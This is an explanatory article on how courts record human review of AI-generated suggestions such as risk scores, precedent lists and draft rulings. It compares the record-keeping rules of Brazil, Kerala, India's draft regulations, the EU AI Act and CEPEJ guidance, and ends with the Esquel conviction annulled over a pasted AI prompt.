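# Records of human review of algorithmic suggestions in courts

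## Algorithmic suggestions in courts and what a review record is

Courts in many countries use software that gives judges and their staff material for decisions, such as a score estimating whether a defendant will miss a hearing, a list of precedents, or a draft ruling. Such an output is an algorithmic suggestion if a judge or court officer receives it as a basis for a decision. Court rules commonly require a human to review the suggestion before it takes effect. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, commits the judiciary to using AI to support judges' decisions, not to replace them.

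A review record is a stored account of how a person handled one algorithmic suggestion in one case. It documents validation, in which a person checks the suggestion and then adopts, corrects or rejects it. Signing the resulting order is a separate act, and a signature doesn't show whether anyone checked the draft. If the losing party later complains that a machine decided the case, the court will need more than the signature to answer the complaint.

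### The kinds of suggestion

Researchers have studied risk scores more closely than any other kind of algorithmic suggestion in courts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, turns nine factors about a defendant into a score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant, comes with little documentation of how it works. With both tools, the judge sees the score and then decides on bail or sentence, often against the score.

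The judge has reason to look further, because the scores are only moderately accurate. One systematic review examined how well six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, distinguish people who go on to offend or abscond from people who do not. It found values between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Retrieved precedents come from legal research tools. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 38.4% reported using the AI research function in Westlaw, a legal database, at least rarely. More judges reported using it than any other AI tool. A list of precedents is a set of claims about the law, and some may be false. One judge told the researchers about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven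 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts study, which found that some early adopters among US judges use generative AI (systems that produce text) to condense lengthy filings. Summaries save reading time, but a judge who reads only the summary cannot see what it leaves out.

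The most extensive algorithmic suggestions are draft rulings. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, has a system called Logos that lets its judges generate case reports and draft decisions. Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* that the court was preparing to train them in AI in November 2026. A draft decision normally contains a summary, a choice of precedents and a proposed outcome, so the reviewer has several things to check, but a single approval covers the whole text.

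Alerts flag something for attention. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft released for comment in June, would allow courts to use AI to spot defects in new filings and fraud in administrative processes. Some US chambers already use similar tools. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues uses WestCheck to verify citations, and another reported that staff may occasionally run a Westlaw tool to identify briefs written by AI. Human review of alerts is awkward to record because, when the software misses a defect, no alert appears and nobody has anything to validate.

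### How common the practice is in 2026

By July 2026, 94% of Brazil's judiciary used AI, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies and 27% of city governments, according to Camargo (2026) in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*. In its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, counted 82 court projects that generate content such as summaries and drafts, 57 that classify or predict, and 17 that do both. Courts had 92 projects in regular use, or 58.6% of the total.

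The American figures are lower and more detailed. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 federal judges in four types of court, and 112 (22.3%) responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Few judges reported using AI to draft documents filed in cases (1.8%) or to inform decisions (4.5%). Williams (2026) cites the survey in *From Process to Evidence* as a sign that guidance for judges is timely.

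Judges with strong views on AI may have been more, or less, willing to answer the survey, and only six appeal judges did. It closed a year ago, so it probably understates use at the end of 2026. Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves by ticking "I don't use AI in my work" two questions after reporting that they used one of the listed AI tools, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, infrequent use or both. Some judges were unsure whether their clerks used AI at all, and 24.1% had no official policy for their chambers. If judges cannot reliably say in a confidential survey whether they and their staff use AI, their memory is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

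### Human in the loop, and automation bias

Required review is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that no output takes effect until a human has reviewed it. The Supreme Court of India defines it in the draft regulations as a governance process that subjects a system's outputs to "mandatory human review, supervision and verification", with final authority, responsibility and accountability resting "at all times with a human".

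That definition requires both responsibility and verification, and courts can meet the first far more easily. A judge takes responsibility by signing, but someone has to do the work of verification in each case. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge interviewed in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), had moved to a civil court with what he called an absurd volume of repetitive cases. He took the post assuming he would use AI to get through them, and he and his team built a workflow around it. He said this was not "a blind delegation" because he had always insisted that his team check everything. He may well be right, but a litigant in his court has only his word for it, and thorough checking is hard with the volume of cases that makes AI attractive.

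Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can occur even when reviewers act in good faith. A clerk who has read forty sound drafts may read the next one faster, and the approval on file will look the same as one that took an hour.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges override risk scores (depart from what they suggest) at high rates, and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Researchers who study how people use machines call the aim "appropriate reliance", which Williams explains as relying on a tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. A judge can fall short of this by rejecting good suggestions or by accepting bad ones. Knowing that a court requires review is not enough to tell which of these is happening there.

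### What a review record is not

Courts already keep or publish several things that people take for a review record.

The closest thing to a review record is the system log, the automatic, time-stamped trace of what the software did and what its users clicked. Williams notes, for example, that New York's courts retain the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records open to audit and disclosure. Such a log is good evidence about events. If it shows that a twelve-page draft was opened at 2:02 and approved at 2:04, an auditor can fairly doubt that anyone read it. If the gap were forty minutes, the auditor would know only that the file was open that long. The log does not record what comparisons the reviewer made or why a passage stayed in. A good review record will take times and versions from the log and add this information.

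Brazil treats public disclosure of a court's AI use separately from internal recording. Under the National Council of Justice's resolution, judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's systems must automatically register its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to council data reported by Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. A court could therefore hold an internal record of AI use in a case without the parties ever learning of it. It could also disclose AI use in every judgment but keep no record of any review. Registering AI use, even automatically, does not record whether anyone validated the output.

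A judgment's written reasons, however fluent, are weak evidence of human checking when a machine can produce them, though lawyers may be inclined to treat them as sufficient. Reasons justify the outcome to the parties and to a higher court, but they need not describe how the judge reached it. When the suggestion is a draft ruling, the software may have written the reasons too. In 2025, two US judges acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that turned out to contain errors, according to PYMNTS.

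Technical documentation describes a system across all its cases. India's draft would require each court to keep a register of its approved AI systems, with their purposes, suppliers, approval dates, audits and incidents. It would also require an assessment of each system's design, training data and risks before approval. This information is useful for deciding whether a court should have the tool, but it doesn't show a party what happened to the suggestion in her own case. Williams also points out that in New York, approval by the court technology division means that a product is technologically safe to use, not necessarily that it suits a particular task.

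### A thin entry and four questions

If software drafted the order in a claim for an unpaid debt, the court's file might contain only the line "AI used, output reviewed." That line may be true, but it is nearly useless because it would read the same whether a judge spent an hour on the draft or a trainee glanced at it.

A fuller entry would record that a named clerk compared the draft with the claim and the defence, opened four of the five judgments it cited, and removed the fifth after failing to find it. It would also record that the judge then read the corrected draft, disagreed with the interest calculation and rewrote it. It would identify the version of the system that produced the draft and keep the original text beside the final one. Unlike the thin entry, it would show who validated the suggestion, which version of the system produced it, which sources the system and the reviewer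 consulted, and whether the reviewer was free to disagree.

Naming the validator, the person who reviewed the suggestion, makes that person answerable for the review. The party can ask whether the validator had the authority to do it, and an appeal court can see whether the judge weighed the disputed point or merely received it from an assistant. An auditor can count each person's validations and ask for an explanation if, for example, one clerk made three hundred in one day.

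The version is the exact state of the system that produced the suggestion: the model, its settings, the instructions it ran on and the index of documents it could search. A product name is too vague because, as Williams observes, the performance of AI models is often unstable even within a named version. Suppose the court discovers in June that its drafting tool miscalculated interest throughout March. With versions on file, an auditor can find every affected case, a party can check whether hers is among them, and an appeal court can consider whether the fault affected the order. Without versions, the court has to search by date, which is unreliable if someone changed the settings during the month.

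Sources matter because some errors are harder to see than others. If a draft cites a fabricated case, anyone with a legal database can look for it. But a controlling precedent that the software failed to retrieve won't appear in the draft at all, and Williams argues that a reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the work. Separate lists of what the system retrieved and what the reviewer opened at least give the losing party's lawyer somewhere to look. If the leading case is on neither list, the lawyer has a concrete ground to raise, and the appeal court can check it without guessing what the judge read.

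Freedom to disagree is the hardest of the four to record. It depends partly on the software, which must let the reviewer reject or rewrite a suggestion, and partly on how much time the reviewer had, whether a departure required extra paperwork, and whether a superior would object. An entry can preserve some of this, such as the options on the screen and any reason the reviewer had to give for choosing one. A party could use those details to argue that the judge never exercised independent judgment, and an appeal court could check the argument against them. An auditor would compare many entries to calculate the override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject or rewrite, and see whether reviewers in that court ever disagree.

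## What rules for courts require to be recorded

Brazil and the Indian state of Kerala already have rules on what courts must record when they use AI. The Supreme Court of India has published draft rules, and the European Union's AI Act will add duties for many judicial systems from December 2027. All four texts protect a reviewer's power to reject an algorithmic suggestion, but none requires courts to keep rejected suggestions. Only Kerala's clearly requires an entry about human checking each time a court uses a tool.

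These rules mainly regulate systems, covering which tools a court may adopt, how risky each one is, and who audits it. They produce good records about the tool, but a party needs records about her own case to find out who validated the suggestion, on which version and from which sources.

### Brazil's resolution

Brazil has the most detailed rules in force, in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts twelve months from publication, until March 2026, to adapt existing projects.

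Brazil's rules for AI in courts divide systems into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk classes, and some record-keeping duties depend on the class. Article 10 prohibits systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict offending or reoffending, when the prediction would be used to support the reasons for a judicial decision. A Brazilian judge could hardly base a bail decision on a score like those of the PSA or COMPAS, so human review in Brazil mostly concerns text, such as summaries, lists of precedents and drafts.

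Article 13 comes close to requiring a review record for high-risk systems. Before putting such a system into use, a court must provide for a record of the automated sources and the degree of human supervision that contributed to the system's results. Auditors must then examine the record regularly. The article can be read as letting a court grade the degree of supervision either once for the whole system ("a judge reviews every output") or case by case. Its reference to results suggests individual outputs, but it appears in a list of measures to adopt before launch, which suggests a single description. The court does not have to name the person who did the supervising under either reading.

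Article 13 also calls for automatic system logs wherever they are technically possible. The logs are meant for evaluating accuracy and robustness, detecting discriminatory results and identifying misuse. To identify misuse, a court would probably have to log user accounts, so the logs may well include names. Those names would show who used the system, but the logs could meet all of their purposes without showing whether a clerk had opened any of the judgments cited in a draft.

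Many of the tools that write text for judges fall outside Article 13. The resolution's annex classifies producing supporting texts for judicial acts as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work, decides the final version and gives the instructions, especially on preliminary issues and the merits. Summaries and searches for relevant precedents are also low-risk, on similar conditions. Systems that reach conclusions about how the law or precedents apply to particular facts are high-risk.

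A draft ruling can fall on either side of that line. If a judge decides that a claim fails and has the software write up the decision, the software is producing a supporting text. If the software proposes that the claim fails and the judge agrees, the software has reached a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts. The two finished rulings might be identical. A court could establish who decided first only from the instructions and the original output, which it has no duty to keep for low-risk tools. A court that had wrongly classed its drafting tool as low-risk would therefore have little evidence of the mistake. The national committee that helps supervise the resolution can reclassify a tool, but it would have just as little evidence.

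Some duties apply to both classes. Article 19 requires the automatic internal registration described earlier whenever generative AI helps to draft a judicial act. Article 21 requires usage logs to clearly label whatever an AI system has produced automatically. Together, these records let a court list and count its AI-assisted rulings.

Even the count may have gaps. If a court doesn't provide its own AI tool for judicial work, Article 19 lets judges and staff subscribe privately to a commercial one. They must be trained, must keep confidential material out of the tool unless they anonymise or otherwise protect it, and may not use it for high-risk purposes. A court's case system can't automatically register what a judge pastes in from a chatbot in another window, so the resolution relies on the judge, or the staff member's manager, to report the use to the court. The contradictory answers in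 the American survey of federal judges suggest that such reports may be incomplete.

### Versions, sources and names in Brazil

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça has unusually specific rules on model versions. Under Article 21, a court's electronic case system must show on its main screen which models it uses, along with each model's version and registration code from Sinapses, the council's platform for storing, testing and auditing judicial AI. The screen must also show when the court last updated this information. The court must revise the list at least every twelve months and whenever the models or their versions change significantly.

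A clerk can thus see which version she is using now. She can find out which version produced a draft in March only if someone kept a copy of the March list or the court's updates to Sinapses, and she must then match the dates. The match is only as reliable as the record of changes, and Article 21 covers significant changes. A court might not regard new standing instructions or a new document index as a change of model, though either can alter a draft. Canada's federal impact assessment addresses this more directly because it includes a question on whether the audit trail identifies the version used for each decision.

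Article 20 makes reconstruction harder still. Contracts for generative AI must provide for privacy by design, including the option not to store the history of questions and prompts, or to delete it. This protects the parties, since prompts may contain private facts about them. But a Brazilian court that deletes prompts also destroys part of the version and the best evidence of whether the judge or the software decided the outcome. New York's courts, by contrast, retain their prompts.

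Article 27, on data integrity, covers the data from which developers build a model. It requires version control and audit trails for this data, and a copy of every dataset behind each relevant version of a model. If the files are too large to keep for long, the court may plan their disposal, but it must keep a dataset for at least one year after replacing or changing it. Even complete records of this kind won't show a losing party which precedents the system retrieved for her claim.

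Article 32 does more to help the reviewer during the review itself. It requires that users inside the court be able to examine the generated content in detail, along with the data used to produce it, and have access to the system's premises and method. If a draft relies on five judgments, the clerk should be able to see which five. The article does not require the court to save what was displayed, so a year later the court may be unable to show what the clerk saw, let alone which judgments she opened.

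The resolution's strongest provisions protect the freedom to disagree with the AI. Article 10 prohibits systems whose results people can't review or change. Article 32 says the AI's proposal is not binding and guarantees that it can be corrected, and Article 34 requires systems to let the competent judge modify whatever the AI produces, where applicable. A drafting screen with only an "accept" button would break these rules. But none of the three articles requires a record of whether a judge has ever used this freedom.

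No article of the resolution requires a court to record the reviewer's name. Article 39 comes closest, requiring a court to account publicly for each AI system and name the people responsible for carrying out the work and reporting on it. These people are responsible for a project and needn't include the clerk who checked a particular draft. The resolution also makes the judge fully responsible for every decision and the information in it, but the judge already signs the ruling, so this adds no record beyond the signature. Spanish law comes closer to requiring a record of the reviewer, because an assisted draft has no effect as a ruling until the competent judge or official validates it.

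The resolution also does not require courts to keep suggestions that judges reject or correct, which may be its most serious omission. The council can count AI-assisted rulings across Brazil, but without the original suggestions to compare with the final texts, nobody can calculate how often judges override them.

If a Brazilian clerk handled the unpaid-debt claim described earlier, a court that followed the resolution to the letter could show that generative AI had helped with the order and, with some work, which model was probably in use that week. It could also prove that the judge had been able to change the draft. But it might have no evidence that the clerk removed a citation to a judgment she could not find, or that the judge recalculated the interest.

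### Kerala's audit of every use

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy for the state's district courts that contains the most demanding record-keeping duty in any of these texts. Courts must keep a detailed audit of every instance in which they use AI tools, including the tools used and the human verification process adopted.

Kerala's rule requires an entry for each use of a tool, while Brazil's resolution mostly covers systems as a whole. The entry must also describe how the output was checked, which a system log leaves out. For example, a clerk who compares a machine translation with the original deposition and corrects two sentences can record that work in the entry.

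The rule leaves much of the detail to the clerk. A sensible entry would name the person who did the checking, but a court could arguably comply by writing only "checked against the original". The entry must identify the tool, but the rule does not mention versions. The sources appear only if the clerk chooses to describe her checking in that much detail. The policy bars courts from using AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, so rejecting a suggestion is consistent with the policy, but it does not require anyone to keep the rejected suggestion.

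Volume may be the harder test. Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, reports that the High Court has since made Adalat AI mandatory across the state for recording witness statements. Each statement counts as an instance of use under the policy. The duty is manageable for an occasional translation but heavy when it applies to every witness in every district court. Clerks under that pressure will probably settle on a standard phrase, which an auditor could find repeated thousands of times after a few months.

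### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's draft AI regulations would cover all courts in India, as well as tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. The Court published the draft on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June. On 16 June, the Court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline to 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported on 18 July that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, a lawyers' body, had urged caution in deploying AI in the courts.

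The Court does not appear to have finalised the text. Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. Even a final version would not bind every court at once, because Regulation 1 lets the Chief Justice of India set the starting date for the Supreme Court and each High Court's chief justice set one for the courts below. Different provisions may also start on different dates. Kerala's policy could therefore remain in force in its district courts for some time.

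#### The waiver of verification

Under Regulation 8(3), any AI output that a court uses is advisory, and the court must take reasonable care to verify its accuracy before using it. But the officer responsible for using the tool may dispense with verification if he or she records the reasons in writing. If a tool serves only administrative functions, the court also need not verify each output before using it once the AI Secretariat, the staff office that supports each court's AI committee, has certified that the tool is reliable.

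Under the first exception, an officer who skips the check has to record the reasons, but an officer who performs it does not have to record anything. An auditor would therefore be unable to distinguish an officer who checked carefully from one who forgot, since the file would be empty in both cases. The draft also sets no standard for the reasons, so "urgent matter" might be enough.

Other provisions limit the waiver, but it's unclear how far. Regulation 20 forbids AI to perform adjudication or sentencing without a mandatory human in the loop, which the draft defines to include verification, and no authority may relax that prohibition. Regulation 19 requires nominated officers to verify the permitted uses, including legal research, translation and summaries. Yet Regulation 8(3) is worded generally and lets the responsible officer dispense with verification, and the draft does not specify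 which provision prevails. On a broad reading of the waiver, a judge could decide a case using a research memo that nobody had verified, as long as an officer had recorded the reasons for waiving verification.

#### The Designated Officer

The draft's closest equivalent to a validator is the Designated Officer, a judicial or court officer whom the responsible authority nominates to "supervise, verify, and take responsibility for" the use of a specified AI system. Unlike Brazil's resolution, this definition links checking with responsibility.

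But each nomination covers a whole system. A High Court could nominate one officer for a transcription tool that serves fifty courtrooms, and his name would then be attached to every transcript without showing who had listened to any recording. For transcripts, the draft also requires a Designated Officer to review them and certify their accuracy. A certificate normally carries a name and a date, so only here would the Supreme Court of India in effect require the validator's identity to be recorded case by case.

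Legal research, retrieval of precedents and summaries get no such certificate. This seems backwards, because the draft would best document the outputs that are easiest to check later. Anyone who doubts a transcript can play the recording, whereas a missing precedent is much harder to spot.

Regulation 8(1) makes an officer solely accountable for any decision she makes with AI, which gives her a strong personal reason to want better records. She cannot excuse a palpably incorrect decision by blaming a hallucination (a plausible but false output) or an opaque system. If a false citation got through despite honest checking, a review record would be her best protection, but the draft does not ensure that she would have one.

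#### Registers, incidents and disclosure

Chapter V of the draft, Regulations 35 to 45, deals with oversight. The assessment that precedes approval must cover how the system will comply with human review. The authority may also order a trial in a closed environment, and no court may use the trial's outputs in a real decision. Once a court has approved the system, the system goes into the AI Register.

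That register does not have to list a product's version, so an entry could stay the same even if the supplier replaced the underlying model and kept the product's name. The draft requires supplier contracts to cover technical documentation and cooperation with audits, but does not expressly require them to cover notice of updates. The authority may prescribe further details for the register, so it could require the version without amending the regulations.

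The incident database in Regulation 39 comes closest to preserving a rejected suggestion. The officer who supervises a tool must immediately report any malfunction, error or bias with potential legal consequences, and the AI Secretariat must record the incident's type, cause, consequences and remedy. If a clerk finds that a machine-written memo cites a judgment that does not exist, and the supervising officer reports it, the database will hold an account of the rejected suggestion. The database would not record an ordinary disagreement, such as a judge doubling a proposed award that seems too low, because there is no malfunction to report.

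Under Regulation 40 of the draft, the supervising officer keeps full discretion to accept, modify or reject any output and must use independent professional judgment. A review record could easily include a field showing which of these three options the officer chose for each suggestion, but the draft does not require the choice to be recorded.

Regulation 43 of the draft covers what parties are told about the use of AI, and it sets uneven requirements for filers and courts. A court may require anyone who files AI-assisted material to disclose the system used, the nature and extent of the assistance, and the steps taken to verify the content. Those details would make a fair record of review, but the power covers only submissions to the court. When the court itself uses AI, it must inform the parties if the tool materially assists in work that may affect their proceedings, and it must declare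 the use in the format of Annexure II. Much of the regulation's value depends on whether that format requires as much detail as courts can demand of lawyers or only a ticked box, but the copy that the Court circulated in June ends at Regulation 57 and contains no annexures.

The draft's remedy for litigants is also narrow. Regulation 52 lets a party apply to the court when a prohibited use of AI has harmed them. If the use was permitted but nobody checked the output, the party must rely on the ordinary law, and may have to show what happened without a record.

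### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, explain the effect on courts. The list in Annex III includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. That description fits a tool that drafts rulings and probably many research tools. The Act's recitals exclude purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments.

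Article 6 also exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, or only prepares for an assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is only preparation. This resembles the argument over low-risk drafting in Brazil and has the same weakness, because a judge who reads only the summary has let the preparation shape the decision.

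Article 12 requires systems that remain high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, including judicial ones, the article specifies nothing further about what a log must contain.

The one exception is Article 12(3), which lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The verifiers must be identified because Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from these systems separately before anyone acts on it.

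EU lawmakers therefore considered a duty to name the validator, found it workable, and imposed it for a single use. A draft judgment is harder to verify than a face match because it may not have one right answer. But logging who reviewed it and when is no harder, so difficulty is a poor reason to leave those details out.

Article 14 covers the power to disagree with a system much more fully than the recording of that disagreement. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court that complies will have the names of its overseers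 somewhere, perhaps in a staffing plan, but the Act does not require it to link any of them to a particular ruling.

The rules cover system versions indirectly. The provider's technical documentation must state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, so a version history should exist. How the supplier builds the log determines whether an auditor can connect that history to a given draft.

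Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a court, because a party may learn of a fault long after judgment and an appeal can easily take longer than that. A court could reasonably conclude that the purpose of a judicial tool calls for a much longer period, but it would have to reach that conclusion itself.

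The phrase "under their control" could matter as much as the number of months, because the supplier of a standard product may hold the detailed logs and the court may have only what the contract gives it. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network of member states. Of 33 respondents, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74% of those referred to standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. It is also uncertain whose duties apply, because the high-risk list depends on a system's intended purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot didn't design it to interpret law for judges. A court that uses one that way may take on the provider's obligations itself under Article 25.

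#### When the duties apply

None of these duties binds courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including judicial ones, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

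Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarifies the scope of this grace period. A court that installs a drafting tool in 2027 might be able to run it for some years before Article 12 governs its logs, although a tool built on generative AI may well change enough to lose the grace period sooner.

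### Guidance from CEPEJ and UNESCO

CEPEJ's guidelines do not bind courts, but they go further than the binding texts on two points. First, they call for "full traceability of AI reasoning processes", which they explain, with reference to an international standard, as detailed system logs of data inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. Second, under the guidelines, a system should be able to indicate the specific sources of each statement it generates. If those sources were recorded, a reviewer could trace a sentence in a draft to the judgment it is based on, and an auditor could do the same a year later.

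The other advance is that, in CEPEJ's view, parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling were produced with AI assistance. A court could hardly honour that right without keeping the AI's draft, since it would have nothing to compare with the final text. The guidelines therefore imply a duty to retain drafts, though they never state it and no binding text requires it. How much of this parties can obtain is disputed in several countries.

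Some of the guidance is unrealistic. It recommends that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. A court using Copilot or ChatGPT can hardly claim to meet that condition.

The guidelines also limit what a judge may be required to record. Judges must not have to justify departing from an AI recommendation, and designers should remove any mechanism that obliges or pressures them to do so. A compulsory "reason for rejection" box would go against this, even though the answers might be useful to an auditor. The software can still record the override by saving its own draft and the judge's final text, so that a comparison shows what changed without the judge having to explain it. India's draft handles this point better, since it requires reasons for omitting a check but not for disagreeing.

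UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. The guidelines list auditability as a principle and, like CEPEJ's, are not binding.

### The rules compared

A court could assemble most of a sound record from these texts. It could adopt Kerala's entry for each use, add the model version as Brazil does, attach the sources of each statement as CEPEJ recommends, and itself answer the questions that India's draft lets it ask lawyers. It would still have to choose on its own to name the reviewer and keep the original draft, but neither step is technically difficult.

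In the table, "required" means the text obliges someone to record the fact or, in the last column, to guarantee the freedom. "Implied" means the fact would probably emerge from something else the text requires, and "absent" means a court could comply without having a record of the fact. CEPEJ's guidelines are only recommendations.

| Rule | Who validated the suggestion | Which version produced it | Which sources the system and reviewer consulted | Whether the reviewer could reject it |
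|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Conselho Nacional de Justiça, in force | Absent; the court names only those responsible for the system | Implied; the main screen shows current versions, but outputs need not carry them | Required for the system's sources in high-risk tools; absent for the reviewer's | Required; no record of rejections |
| Kerala: High Court policy, in force | Implied by the record of the verification process | Absent; the entry gives the tool only | Implied, if the entry describes the checking in detail | Implied by the ban on AI findings and the duty to verify; no record of rejections |
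| India: Supreme Court of India, draft | Implied by the certificate for transcripts and by the Designated Officer's nomination elsewhere | Absent from the register's required particulars | Absent | Required; only reported errors leave a trace |
| EU: AI Act, for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | Absent for judicial systems; required for remote biometric identification | Implied by the technical documentation | Absent for judicial systems | Required; no record of rejections |
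| Council of Europe: CEPEJ, guidance | Implied by logs of user interactions | Absent | Recommended for the system's sources; absent for the reviewer's | Recommended, with no duty to give reasons |

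## Who validated the suggestion

A validator is the identified person who checks an algorithmic suggestion, then adopts, corrects or rejects it, and is accountable for doing so. A court file may name several people without naming a validator. In the unpaid-debt claim, for example, a clerk might ask the software for a draft order, a secretary might correct the spelling and the judge might sign it. The judge would be legally responsible for every line, but the order would have no validator if nobody had compared the draft with the claim and the defence.

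One person may do all of these jobs, and in a small court often does. The record still has to list them separately, because each job leaves a name beside a text, but only validation involves checking whether the text is right.

### What counts as validation

Peralta (2026), in *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes*, says that a reviewer validating a machine's draft must verify the sources, compare the facts with the file, test whether the law fits, check the argument for inconsistencies, look for important omissions and ask whether the result suits the particular case. He does not count correcting the draft's style or reading it quickly as validation. Peralta is an independent consultant on AI in legal work in Argentina, so he may gain if courts and law firms adopt demanding standards.

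In the debt claim, checking the draft means reading the judgments it cites, comparing the sum with the contract, confirming that the interest rule applied on the date of the loan, and looking for any argument by the defendant that the draft ignored. Peralta recommends a more thorough check the closer the software gets to the decision itself. A chronology of the hearings needs less scrutiny than a proposed finding on the evidence.

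He adds six questions that someone should be able to answer afterwards:

- Which system did the person use?
- For what task?
- On what input?
- Through which sources or document stores?
- With what limits or permissions?
- With what human intervention?

None of the standard's six questions requires a name, even though the standard is meant to keep work attributable to a responsible human. A court could answer the last one with "reviewed by staff". A review record has to name the person who did the check, state what that person checked, and name who then adopted the result.

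Peralta derives his standard from lawyers' existing duties of diligence, competence and supervision. He does not test it, so his article offers no evidence of how long the six checks take or how many errors they catch. A judge with hundreds of repetitive cases may not have time for all six in every case. An entry that lists the checks a clerk made ("sources and sums, not omissions") would then be more useful than "validated", which could mean anything from one check to six.

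### Spain's Article 57

Article 57 of Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 separates validation from signature. It covers "assisted" acts, in which the justice system's own software generates all or part of a draft that may support a ruling. The draft takes effect only if a judge, a prosecutor or a *letrado* (the legally trained official who runs a court office) validates the final text, acting within their own powers and under their own responsibility. The law also requires whatever identification, authentication or electronic signature applies to that kind of document.

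Article 57 requires both validation and a signature, so a signed draft that nobody validated should fail the test. This is hard to prove because the article does not define validation or require a separate record of it. A court could build a screen on which one click both validates and signs, and the file would then contain the same evidence whether or not the judge had studied the draft.

Article 57 also limits who can validate a draft. Even if a law student on placement checks every citation well, only the competent official can turn the draft into a ruling. As worded, the article covers only drafts from the justice system's own software. It does not mention a judge who pastes a passage from a private chatbot, which appears to be what happened in Argentina.

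### The Esquel conviction

On 4 June 2025 a judge sitting alone in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. The case rested largely on footage from security cameras near the flat and on an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The defence had asked the judge to exclude both because it had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the footage, and because the expert's report was dated later than the notified date of the examination.

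The judge rejected these objections in point IV of his ruling. Just above point IV, the three appeal judges found a line he had evidently not meant to include: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the conviction on 15 October, although the defence had not raised the point. They ordered a new trial before another judge.

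Chubut's highest court had approved its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) two months before the conviction. The directives allow judges to use generative AI but forbid them to delegate decisions to it, and they require trained professionals to review every result before it enters a case. The Esquel judges inferred that the ruling must also note what help the judge had asked the AI for.

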